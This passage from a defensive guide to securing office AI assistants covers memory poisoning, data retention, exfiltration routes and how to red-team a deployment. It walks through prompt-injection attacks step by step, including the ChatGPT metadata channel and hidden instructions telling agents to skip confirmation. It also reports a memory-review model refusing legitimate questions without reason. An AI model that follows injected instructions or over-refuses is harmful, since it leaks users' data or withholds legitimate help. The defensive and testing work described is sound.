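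Showing labels without enforcing them was worse for the cautious models, because the software later merged the user's answer with the old untrusted entry. The merged entry took the lower trust level, so the model asked the same question again. Enforcement solved this problem with a rule against merging trusted and untrusted entries.

The study also tested an expiry rule that deleted untrusted entries after 20 sessions. The rule removed some genuine details along with false ones. Claude Sonnet, Gemini and Llama, which had lost nothing before the rule was added, lacked the right detail for 1% to 4% of requests.

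Labelling memories with their origin was most useful after an attack. When Motwani withdrew every hostile document, the software could delete all the planted memories that had a label. Without labels, 67% to 93% of the saved planted memories remained, because nothing linked them to the documents. Motwani did not count how many genuine memories the clean-up also removed.

These results are more recent than Trojan Hippo's but come from an easier test. The planted texts were simple and never adapted to the defence. The simulated user always knew the right answer, whereas Ruth might check a supplier's account number by opening the same fraudulent email. Approval works only if people read what they approve. With Llama, which proposed the false value every time, the attack's success rate rose to 15% when the user accepted half of the bad requests. ChatGPT's list of sources and Claude's links to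 old chats help a user trace an answer but, unlike this defence, don't stop the assistant from acting on an untrusted memory.

Checking every memory also has drawbacks when nobody is attacking. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, although the test could have missed a loss of a few points. Using all four increased the text the model processed by 4.5%. One defence, a model that reviewed memories at retrieval, withheld at least one memory on 15% of questions, and an audit of 50 sampled refusals found no good reason for 48 of them. The check on origin had no measured drawback, but only because every message in the test came from the user, so the result is weak evidence for an assistant that reads mail.

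### How long the data lasts

Deleting old material limits what a thief can take, but one deletion rarely reaches every copy.

| Product | How long data stays | What deletion can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. | Disconnecting an app leaves the past chats that used its content. |
| Claude | Memory follows the organisation's retention policy for chats. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days on business plans. | Memory entries remain when the chat behind them expires. |
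| Gemini app | Google keeps chats for 18 months by default, or up to 72 hours if history is off. | Rules in Vault, Google's archiving tool, override a user's deletion. |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Memories stay in the user's mailbox folder. | Deleting a saved memory leaves what Copilot has inferred from chats. |

To remove a fact from ChatGPT, Ruth has to delete the saved memory and the chat where it first appeared, then check her other chats, files and connected apps for it. ChatGPT may learn the fact again from any copy she leaves. For Copilot, Microsoft says the user should delete the saved memory, then either turn off personalisation from chat history, which removes everything Copilot has inferred from that history, or ask an administrator for help.

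Administrators' powers also differ between products. Microsoft's legal-discovery tools let them search, export and delete Copilot memories. Owners of an organization's Claude account cannot view or edit a member's individual memories, although their data exports include them. In Gemini's side panels, administrators decide whether users may delete conversations, according to Google's *Manage Gemini in Workspace conversation history settings*.

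Retention periods can run longer than they appear to. Anthropic's *Custom Data Retention Controls for Claude Enterprise* explains that the period starts from the last activity, so a chat reopened every month may never expire under a 90-day rule. The Gemini app still stores data for 72 hours when the setting is "off", which Google (2025) says it needs to run the service and process feedback. An organisation that uses a copied index should also ask the supplier how soon deleted files are removed from it.

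Short retention makes attacks harder to investigate, because investigators may need old versions of a memory to find out when a false entry was added. Microsoft (2026) is developing a way to retain past versions of Copilot memories for this purpose. The feature would give investigators a record they now lack, but it would also keep text that the user thought was gone.

A court can override all of these settings. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, including chats that users had deleted, so a small firm on the Team plan could have its deleted chats kept because of a lawsuit it had no part in. The order did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers who had agreed with OpenAI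 that it would store none of their data.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the order. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million consumer chats with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026. A setting that prevents storage protects better against such orders than a promise to delete, because it leaves less to preserve.

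### The legal duty to keep less

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes some of these limits compulsory. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, a principle known as data minimisation. An organisation may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. It must also build these principles into its default settings.

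A memory that saves whatever might be useful one day is hard to reconcile with this duty, because possible future usefulness is barely a purpose. The rules also protect the clients and colleagues whose details appear in Ruth's mail. If one of them validly asks her employer to erase their data, the employer has to search the assistant's memory as well as the mailbox. The employer can do this with Copilot's search tools, but with Claude it would have to find the entry in an export and ask Ruth to delete it.

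The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a nearly identical duty, warned in a January 2026 report that organisations may define an AI agent's purposes too broadly so that it can take on open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more personal information than a task needs. The report set out early thinking rather than binding rules, but it made clear that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data.

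### When memory is worth having

Memory saves people from having to explain themselves again. If Ruth spends two minutes a day repeating who her clients are and how she likes her summaries, that comes to about eight hours over a working year. An assistant with memory can also connect facts she would not have thought to mention. OpenAI says ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and the share of cases in which it followed users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3% (Windows Report, *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*).

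Those figures compare newer memory with older memory, so they don't show how much work memory saves. Trojan Hippo reports that Gemini's average usefulness was 18% without memory and between 74% and 99% with it. But six of the seven tasks in that test required the assistant to remember something, so an assistant without memory was bound to score badly. An employee whose tasks are mostly self-contained would lose much less without memory.

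Ruth can get a good part of the benefit without automatic saving. She could write half a page about each client, keep it in that client's project and update it when something changes. She could put her preferences in custom instructions. The assistant would then start each session with text that she wrote and can read in full. It would miss whatever she forgot to write down, and keeping the notes current would take some of the eight hours.

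This is a sensible starting point for most offices when work involves payments, personnel or outside mail. Automatic memory is easier to justify where the assistant reads little written by strangers, such as in a project for drafting internal training material. An organisation that also wants it for client work should keep a separate memory for each project and turn off background extraction from mail and chat, because Dash and colleagues found much more poisoning in the agent that saved more freely. It should also ask the vendor whether the software, and not just the model, stops the assistant from acting on a memory that came from outside.

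## Separating the reading of untrusted content from sending data out

Suppose a hostile email causes Ruth's assistant to gather her clients' prices and try to send them to a stranger. If the software around the model gives it no way to send anything, the prices get no further than her chat window. This protection works however well the stranger wrote the email, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

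Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. Relying on the model to resist attacks is riskier. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for attacking models in tests, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

Blocking every channel that can send data out would also stop the assistant from answering a client or looking something up on the web. A vendor can instead block particular channels, have the assistant ask the user before sending, forbid dangerous combinations of abilities, or label each piece of data and restrict where it may go.

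### Blocking images, links and web requests

A vendor can stop the assistant from loading outside images and from opening web addresses that it has composed itself. Most vendors make exceptions for a list of trusted domains, and researchers have repeatedly got data out through those exceptions, as they did through Bing and Teams in Copilot. Willison has collected cases from other products:

- **Superhuman**, an email app, could load images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can store data sent to it in a web address. A hostile email made the assistant submit the content of dozens of other emails to the attacker's form.
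- **Salesforce Agentforce** still trusted a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received data about sales leads.
- **Claude Cowork** could contact Anthropic's own servers. PromptArmor's attack supplied the attacker's Anthropic key, and the assistant uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.
- **Microsoft Copilot Cowork** could email the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened the message, its images could send an attacker links for downloading OneDrive files without signing in.

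A domain is safe to trust only if outsiders cannot collect what arrives there. Anyone can open an account with Google or Anthropic, so an attacker may be able to collect data sent to their domains, even though both companies are reputable. An organisation that sets its own list of trusted domains should ask who else can receive data at each one and check periodically that its owner hasn't changed.

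### A hidden exit in ChatGPT

On 8 September 2026, security researchers at Check Point Research published a way to get data out of ChatGPT without contacting an outside website. ChatGPT runs code in containers, closed environments that have no direct internet access and cannot contact other accounts' containers. But the containers all fetched software packages from the same internal server. According to *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts* (Divya, 2026), a container could also attach text to a package's metadata. A container in any other account could then read that text.

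The attack used the server in both directions:

1. The attacker planted an instruction in a shared conversation, in a prompt for the victim to paste, or in a custom version of ChatGPT.
2. The victim asked an ordinary question.
3. ChatGPT answered it, and also fetched a command that the attacker had left in the metadata.
4. Following the command, ChatGPT searched the victim's connected Gmail account and wrote the results into the metadata, in several pieces if necessary.
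5. The attacker's own ChatGPT account read them.

A filter on outside addresses would not have caught this, because the data left the victim's account without leaving OpenAI's systems. The only visible clue was a "Talked to Gmail" label that appeared afterwards. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point warns that other AI platforms may share the design weakness. OpenAI has shut down the server, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point published. The published accounts describe a demonstration but no real theft.

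Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described another hidden route for sending data out in March, this one from ChatGPT's code environment to the public internet. Cato's researchers also got data out of Copilot's code sandbox. Where a product allows it, an organisation can reasonably turn off code execution for employees who handle sensitive mail and don't need to run code.

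### Asking the user before sending

Assistants often send data for legitimate reasons, so a vendor may prefer to have them ask the user first. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires approval before a connected app acts. In Check Point's demonstration, an approval request might have alerted the victim, whose question had nothing to do with email.

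The software has to enforce the request for approval, because an attacker can tell the model to skip it. Willison describes how researchers at the browser company Brave put an instruction on a web page never to ask the user for confirmation. The Fellou browser's assistant read the page, opened the user's Gmail and leaked information from it. Approval also covers only the actions the developer thought to include, so an image that loads automatically or a note in a package's metadata might not trigger a request.

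There is little direct evidence on how well people judge these requests. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) warns that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue" and that attackers can also deceive the person approving. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) mentions users who confirm a warning blindly. Both concerns are plausible, but neither source gives a measured error rate. Motwani's simulated user, who accepted half of the bad requests, illustrates the harm careless approval could do, but the simulation doesn't measure how careless real employees are.

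The number of approval requests is of some concern. If Ruth's assistant sends ten messages a day, she will see about 2,400 requests in a working year, and a hostile one might be the only one she needs to reject. Asking only about new recipients, or only after the assistant has read something from outside, would make each request more noticeable. The request should show the actual recipient and the full content, because a manipulated model could write a summary that hides both.

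### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule applies to whole sessions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three properties, a person must supervise the assistant, or another reliable check must be in place. The rule resembles the lethal trifecta, but property C also covers changes such as deleting a file.

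Meta applies the rule to an invented "Email-Bot" that reads an inbox and sends replies. To remove A, the bot could read mail only from trusted senders. To remove B, it could run in a test environment with no real data. To restrict C, it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft. Having a person check each draft suits Ruth best, because her work depends on real mail and an attacker who breaks into a trusted client's account can send hostile messages from it.

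An assistant may also change its properties during a session. For example, it could research a supplier on the web and then give up its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The change has to be one-way, because otherwise instructions on a hostile web page could make the assistant send the files out after it had read them.

Meta treats a new session as a fresh start because its context is empty. With persistent memory, the context may not be empty, because a note saved from a stranger's email in one session can be loaded into a later one. An organisation that applies Meta's rule should therefore count such a note as untrusted input (A).

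Meta says that even when an assistant follows the rule, an injection can still put false information into an answer, and the assistant can still make its own mistakes.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT has had an optional setting since June 2026 that closes many of its exits together. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes the effects:

| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only, so results may be missing or out of date |
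| Images in answers | Restricted, and ChatGPT may not fetch images from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, the editor for text and code | Users cannot let its code access the network |
| Files | ChatGPT cannot download files for analysis, but users can upload them |
| Apps on Business plans | No live access or write actions that conflict with the mode's protections |
| Apps in workspaces with central management | Whatever administrators have allowed |
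| Memory and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged |

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that with cached browsing, no live request leaves OpenAI's network. An attacker can still write hostile text on a page that ends up in the cache, but the attacker's server won't receive a request carrying Ruth's data. Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode when it launched.

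Lockdown Mode's protection for connectors depends heavily on the plan. In a centrally managed workspace, such as one on the Enterprise plan, administrators must choose which apps and actions Lockdown Mode users can access. OpenAI rates reading from a trusted app as a medium risk and advises against write actions whose results an attacker might see, such as posting to a Slack channel shared with other companies. If an administrator leaves such an action enabled, data could still leak through it even with Lockdown Mode on.

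Lockdown Mode does not stop an injection from planting a false memory. Business users can turn the mode off for a single chat, and the false memory could take effect there. OpenAI says the mode does not guarantee protection. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that on 18 September OpenAI fixed a flaw that let data out despite the mode.

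### Labelling data and checking each send

Information-flow control uses software outside the model to label each piece of data and check the labels before the assistant acts. It can therefore distinguish between sending a client the right file and sending a stranger the wrong one, which rules about whole sessions cannot do.

In the system that Costa and colleagues describe, a label has two parts. The integrity part records whether the data is trusted, *T*, or untrusted, *U*. The confidentiality part lists the people who may read it, *S*. When the assistant combines two pieces of data *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both are, and only people who may read both may read it:

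$$S_{xy} = S_x \cap S_y$$

Two rules then apply when the assistant tries to send something to a set of recipients *R*. The trust rule requires that the action and its contents come only from trusted data. The reader rule requires every recipient to be on the list of permitted readers:

$$R \subseteq S$$

Suppose a supplier's email tells Ruth's assistant to send back a confidential contract:

1. Ruth asks for a summary of the email. The software labels her request as trusted.
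2. The mail tool returns the email. The software labels it untrusted, with Ruth and the supplier as readers. The context, which now includes the email, becomes untrusted too.
3. The model follows the hidden instruction and opens the contract, which only Ruth and her sales team may read. Ruth is the only person who may read both documents, so she is the only permitted reader of the combined context.
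4. The model writes a command to email the contract to the supplier.
5. The software checks the command before running it. The context is untrusted and the supplier is not a permitted reader, so the command breaks both rules and the software blocks it.

The contract was not sent, even though the model was completely fooled. An organisation may want to enforce only one of the rules. If Ruth herself asks the assistant to send the contract to the supplier, and the assistant has read nothing from outside, the trust rule allows this but the reader rule does not. Enforcing only the trust rule lets the software treat the disclosure as Ruth's decision. If only the reader rule is enforced, a hostile email could make the assistant send messages, but only with information that the recipients are allowed to read.

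### CaMeL and FIDES

Under this simple scheme, reading one outside email blocks every trusted action for the rest of the session. Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design avoids this with two models. A privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, extends this idea. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any outside data. Ordinary software runs the program, calling the quarantined model when it needs to extract details from documents. The software also tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before every tool call. A hostile email can therefore supply a false value but cannot add a step to the program.

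FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the main model plan as it goes. If Ruth asks it to summarise her three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, it works like this:

1. The model requests the emails.
2. The software stores their untrusted text out of sight and gives the model a placeholder, such as "#read_emails_0".
3. The model asks a quarantined model to summarise whatever the placeholder stands for. The summary gets a placeholder of its own.
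4. The model writes a command to send that second placeholder to the colleague. The software inserts the summary and sends it.

The main model chose the action and the recipient without seeing untrusted text, so the policy can allow the message even though its content came from outside.

For some tasks, the main model needs information from an email, such as whether the sender wants a meeting, before it can choose the next step. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no and show only that answer to the main model. An attacker might make the answer wrong, but a single "yes" can't contain an instruction to steal files. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, and the software puts them into the calendar event without showing them to the main model.

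Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The table shows results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The percentages are the share of tasks completed without an attack. The last column counts successful injections in separate runs, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged.

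| Set-up | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Rules enforced, nothing hidden | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

Enforcing the rules cut average task completion across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the simple scheme grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Hiding untrusted text was not enough by itself, because the model could choose to open a placeholder, and FIDES let 21 injections through when the rules were not enforced.

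Both models are much less capable than current ones, so their completion rates are now mainly of historical interest. The zeros should apply better to newer models, because software enforces the rules regardless of the model's output.

### What the guarantee assumes

The rules work only if the labels are right. In the AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels therefore covered every place where an attack would appear, so the test showed how the rules perform when no such place is missed. Ruth's company would have to work out for itself which calendar fields, file names and chat channels an outsider can write to.

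Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build AI agents, in May 2026. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious bug report contains instructions for an agent to open a file of secrets and post it publicly. The agent opens the file, but the software blocks the post because the file tool labels the file private. Developers can easily make mistakes, however, because the framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If the developer had forgotten to label the file tool, the secrets would have passed that check.

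The rules also have to cover every way data can leave, but they check only the tool calls that the developer knows about. A developer who believed that ChatGPT's code containers could not send data out would have had no reason to write a rule for them. FIDES also trusts whatever the user types or pastes, so it would trust a prompt filled in by one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found.

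### Harm that the rules still allow

Even with perfect labels, an attacker can corrupt an answer. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model produce an empty summary. If Ruth relies on summaries to spot complaints, a dishonest supplier could use this to hide one. In the meeting example, a hostile email could also fill in a false date or add an unwanted participant. A stricter policy could also require these details to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't schedule meetings from email.

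The rules also do not stop data from going to the wrong one of two permitted recipients. If both the finance director and a trainee may read a salary file, the reader rule allows the assistant to send it to either. In some AgentDojo cases, the policy allowed an attacker to trigger Slack messages that contained no web address and revealed nothing confidential, but such messages could still mislead colleagues.

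An assistant's choices can also reveal secrets. Suppose it posts a reminder in a shared channel only if a confidential bid is below £1 million. Anyone who sees the reminder learns something about the bid, whatever the message says. Twenty such yes-or-no signals can identify one number out of a million. Costa and colleagues say their confidentiality guarantee does not cover such leaks, because a rule strict enough to prevent them would block too much. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this omission and points out that an attacker can leak data efficiently this way. Paul's attack on Claude did so in practice, spelling out private facts through Claude's choice of links.

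### Blocked tasks and the case for finer labels

The rules interfere most when a user wants the assistant to do what an outside document says. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of them, including one to schedule a payment. Ruth would have the same problem if she asked her assistant to pay the invoice in an email or complete a client's onboarding checklist. Costa and colleagues report that only 5% of the office tasks required steps that depended on what the assistant read, compared with about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. The rules would therefore hinder an employee who mostly searches and summarises much less than one who handles payments.

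Defenders of information-flow control reply that many of these losses come from crude labels. If the software labels a whole session untrusted because of one untrusted sentence, it blocks actions that the sentence did not influence. *Sightline* (2026) calls these unnecessary labels "label creep". FIDES already reduces label creep by labelling an email's fields separately, so a hostile message body doesn't have to affect how the software treats the date.

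*Sightline*, from November 2026, tests a way to estimate which inputs influenced each tool call, so that the software can drop the labels from the others. The method removed more label creep than any of the seven alternatives, and significantly more than six of them. It kept the labels on almost all the inputs that carried an attack, and no attack call got past a policy that required trusted data. This is good evidence that finer labels can remove unnecessary restrictions without letting known attacks through, but it doesn't show how many more tasks an assistant would finish. The method also relies on an estimate, which an attacker could try to manipulate, whereas the simple rule treats everything in the context as an influence.

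Costa and colleagues mention a more cautious approach by other researchers, in which the software finds the messages that mattered to the model's answer and has the model write the answer again from those alone. The other messages cannot have influenced the second answer, so the software can safely leave out their labels. The disadvantage is that the model has to run again.

*Language-Based Agent Control* describes ELBA, a system that relaxes a different restriction. A model that has read untrusted text may still use tools, but the labels determine which ones. After reading a stranger's email, for example, it could search a public website but not send a private file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still lists lost usefulness as an open problem, along with deciding how finely to divide and label the context. It also mentions planning methods that take labels into account and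 so need fewer user approvals. FLOWSEAL, in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), applies the same general approach to privacy leaks.

### What an office can use now

Microsoft still calls the version of FIDES in Agent Framework experimental. A company that builds its own mail assistant can use FIDES to block outgoing messages that break a rule or pass them to a person for approval. By default, it hides untrusted text from the main model, which requires extra calls to a quarantined model. It also records its labels and decisions for later audits. Microsoft acknowledges that the labels can be stricter than necessary and that the approval requests give little information about why the software stopped an action.

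A company that buys ChatGPT or Copilot cannot add these labels itself, so it must rely on coarser limits. Ruth's assistant, for example, might be allowed to read her mail but not to browse the live web, run code or send messages. She would copy its drafts into her mail program and send them herself, which takes a few seconds each time and lets her check the recipient. If she later wants the assistant to send routine replies, the company can allow that for a short list of known clients and have her send any email with an attachment herself.

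## Testing the set-up and responding to a compromise

A limit can fail in use even when it is set correctly. In Rovo, for example, a tool that could send data out was still running after administrators had switched off web search. An organisation can find such gaps by attacking a copy of its own set-up, filled with invented data, before it connects real mailboxes. It should repeat the test whenever the model, a connector or a memory setting changes.

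### Building the test

The copy needs the same product, plan, connectors, scopes and approval settings as the original. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier security tests for running a language model inside a program that the researchers wrote themselves. Such tests measure the weaknesses of that program, not those of a product in use. The paper's benchmark, SafeClawArena, runs OpenClaw and two related platforms as an ordinary user would, and simulates only the Google services around them. The equivalent for Ruth's company is a test account with her permissions and settings but invented mail, files, chat and memory entries.

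Testers should plant markers in each source, using invented passwords, prices or names that occur nowhere else. If a marker from the project folder turns up in an outgoing email, the tester knows what leaked and where it came from. Niu and colleagues search nine places for their markers, including the agent's answer, sent messages, memory, changed files and the log of tool calls. An office tester also needs a web server that records every request it receives, because data sent out in an image address may never appear in the chat. Searching for the exact marker will miss one that the assistant has reworded or spelled out letter by letter, as in Paul's attack on Claude, so someone should also read the server's records.

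The tester then plants hostile text in every place where an outsider could put it:

| Route | What the tester plants | What the test user asks |
|---|---|---|
| Email | A supplier's message with hidden instructions | When is the delivery due? |
| Shared file | A guide with a false rule in it | Summarise this guide. |
| Chat | A post in a channel shared with another company | What did we decide about pricing? |
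| Web page | A page on the tester's own server | What does this supplier sell? |
| Prefilled link | A prompt that also tells the assistant to remember something | The user clicks the link. |
| Memory | A false entry, placed there directly | Anything related to the entry |

Placing a false entry in memory directly shows what would happen if every earlier defence failed. For the other routes, one session is not enough, because the harm may appear only after the assistant has saved something. A fuller test runs like this:

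1. Save a copy of the assistant's memory.
2. Have the user ask a question that makes the assistant read the hostile text.
3. End the session and delete the hostile email or file.
4. Run several sessions of ordinary work.
5. Make a request related to the hostile text and look for markers.
6. Compare the memory with the saved copy, then restore the account to its original state.

After each test, the tester should delete any memory entries it left behind, because they could cause a leak in the next test. The tester should also run the same steps with a harmless document, to see which leaks happen without an attack.

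### MemoryDojo: one hostile text, many sessions

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, provide the most detailed test of this kind. They take tasks from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and Slack settings and string them together, with one task per session. Every session starts with an empty context, apart from what the memory system supplies. Two equations describe the cycle:

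$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad\qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

At the start of each session, the retrieval step searches the memory left by the previous session for material relevant to the user's request. At the end, the update step uses the full record of the session to produce the new memory. The attacker can act only once, by adding text to the result of a single tool call. The attacker's goals include getting the assistant to send an email to a set address, recommend a particular hotel or transfer $10.

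The benchmark has 155 sequences. In 93 of them, which run for 3 to 35 sessions, the agent does only one of four kinds of work. Another 31 mix all four kinds and run for up to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences, but the agent starts with an average of 48 earlier conversations in its memory.

Yang and colleagues tested five open-source memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, first using plain hostile text and then text adapted to each system. A second model, given the attack's goal and a description of the memory system, proposed wordings and tried them in a separate practice environment. It received feedback on whether each had failed at storage, at retrieval or when the agent had to act. The practice environment had different tasks and tools from the benchmark, so the results resemble those of an attacker who has practised elsewhere.

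In the table, each cell gives the result for plain text and then for adapted text, in sequences with one kind of work.

| System | What it stores | Stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the attack succeeded | Runs with at least one later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 99%, 98% | 90%, 93% | 21%, 44% | 46%, 71% |
| Graphiti | Sessions, and facts about how people and things relate | 98%, 100% | 33%, 31% | 8%, 9% | 25%, 30% |
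| Letta | A core text that it always loads, plus searchable archives | 99%, 96% | 65%, 72% | 15%, 46% | 17%, 51% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 61%, 77% | 57%, 72% | 8%, 21% | 15%, 40% |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original conversation | 98%, 99% | 86%, 93% | 20%, 30% | 39%, 67% |

A test that stopped after the first session would have missed most of the successful attacks. With adapted text, the attack succeeded in 19% of A-MEM runs in the session where the agent read the text, and in 71% in a later session. For Graphiti, the figures were 4% and 30%.

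Checking only whether a memory system has stored hostile text is a poor way to judge the danger. Graphiti nearly always kept the hostile text, but its search returns extracted facts rather than whole sessions and often left the text out. In Memora, a search can return a harmless fact and then follow its link to the original conversation, retrieving the hostile text as well. An investigator who checks only the facts in Memora could therefore overlook the attack.

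The share of runs with a later success changed a great deal with the conditions:

| System | One kind of work | Same, with the text planted midway | Mixed work | Mixed work, with earlier conversations in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 71% | 52% | 47% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 30% | 11% | 25% | 13% |
| Letta | 51% | 12% | 38% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 40% | 39% | 32% | 22% |
| Memora | 67% | 47% | 60% | 45% |

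Text planted midway has fewer later sessions to affect, which accounts for part of the drop in the second column. On mixed work with an empty memory, Letta had the highest share of later tasks affected, at 14%, and the attack kept succeeding at about the same rate more than 30 sessions later. But when Letta's memory held earlier conversations, the attack never succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing material affects what Letta promotes to its core text. A company that tested a new, empty account could therefore badly misjudge how vulnerable its assistant is, so Ruth's test account should have a few hundred memory entries.

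The results also depend on the model. Text adapted for GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 85% of runs when GPT-5.4-mini used Memora, but in 2% when GPT-5.4-mini used Graphiti. Newer models have since replaced both GPT models, and none of the five memory systems tested is the one used in ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot, so the benchmark is more useful for designing a test than for choosing a product.

### Leaks without an attacker

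An assistant can also leak data while doing exactly what an honest user asked. SafeClawArena has 146 tasks on data that crosses a boundary it should not cross, and in three groups of them nobody plants any hostile text:

- **Outgoing messages and files (22 tasks).** The user asks the agent to send an email or upload a file. The material it attaches contains passwords.
- **Chains of actions (15 tasks).** The user asks for a summary of a project's settings in a Google Doc and an email that tells colleagues about it. The agent copies the passwords into both.
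- **Plain display (11 tasks).** The user asks to see how a project is configured, and the agent prints the passwords in the chat.

A further 12 tasks test whether a secret from one job turns up in another. The user has the agent fix a database connection, then asks it in the same conversation to draft a guide for new staff, and the agent may put the live password in the guide. Memory can also carry a secret from one session to another. In 20 tasks from another part of the benchmark, the user asks the agent to save its findings from an ordinary task for later. The agent saves the password with the findings and repeats it when someone asks about them.

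Across all 146 data-flow tasks, some of which involve hostile messages, Niu and colleagues counted a successful attack in 68% with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw and in 8% with Claude Opus 4.6. Both models are now outdated, and the 8% figure understates how much leaked. The benchmark also scores each task by how much leaked, giving more weight to database passwords than to minor credentials, with a score of 1 meaning that nothing leaked. Claude averaged only 0.67. Even if the 8% of counted attacks had leaked everything, the other tasks must have leaked about a quarter of the weighted secrets on average. A tester should therefore record every marker that leaks, as well as whether the attack reached its goal.

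The same group of tasks shows why a set-up has to be retested after every security change. SeClaw, the most heavily protected of the three platforms, replaced free-form notifications with a tool that has a required text field. Some models that had left passwords out of the free-form notifications then put them in that field.

Ruth's company can adapt these tasks without any hacking skill. The tester puts an invented password in some project notes, asks the assistant to send a supplier an update based on them, and checks whether the email contains the password. If it does, the company could, for example, keep passwords out of the notes or scan outgoing mail for them. These defences differ from those needed against an injection.

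### Reading a clean result

Suppose the company runs *n* independent tests and finds no leak. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 20 tests produce no leaks, the exact 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 14%. With 300 tests and no leaks it is about 1%, and a single leak among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. Even a 1% rate matters when one hostile email can reach hundreds of assistants.

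Even when the total is large, each route may also have received little testing. If 300 clean tests are spread evenly over five routes, each route gets only 60, so the bound for email alone is just under 5%. Repeating the same attack adds less evidence than the number of tests suggests. If the company tries ten wordings 30 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the wording, the 300 tests are equivalent to something closer to ten, with a bound of about 26%.

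An attacker who adapts can succeed more often than any of these bounds, because the bounds hold only if real attacks resemble a random draw from the ones tested. Suppose one wording in 1,000 works almost every time against a given assistant. A tester who tries 300 wordings at random has a 74% chance of missing all such wordings and would correctly report that under 1% of wordings succeed. An attacker who searches until one works, and then sends only that one, would succeed against nearly everyone. The adapted text in MemoryDojo had this kind of advantage, raising the share of Letta runs in which the attack later succeeded from 17% to 51%.

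Part of the test budget should therefore go to someone who can revise the attack after each failure, by hand or with a program. The test report should include how many attempts that person had and what they knew about the set-up. A result such as "no leak after 500 revisions by a tester who knew our settings" is more useful to a decision-maker than a percentage from a fixed list of attacks, though it is still not a guarantee.

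### What the logs record

The test is also a chance to find out what an administrator would see during a real attack. For each leak, someone who did not run the test should try to reconstruct it from the logs alone. The records differ a lot between products and plans:

| Product | Useful records | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
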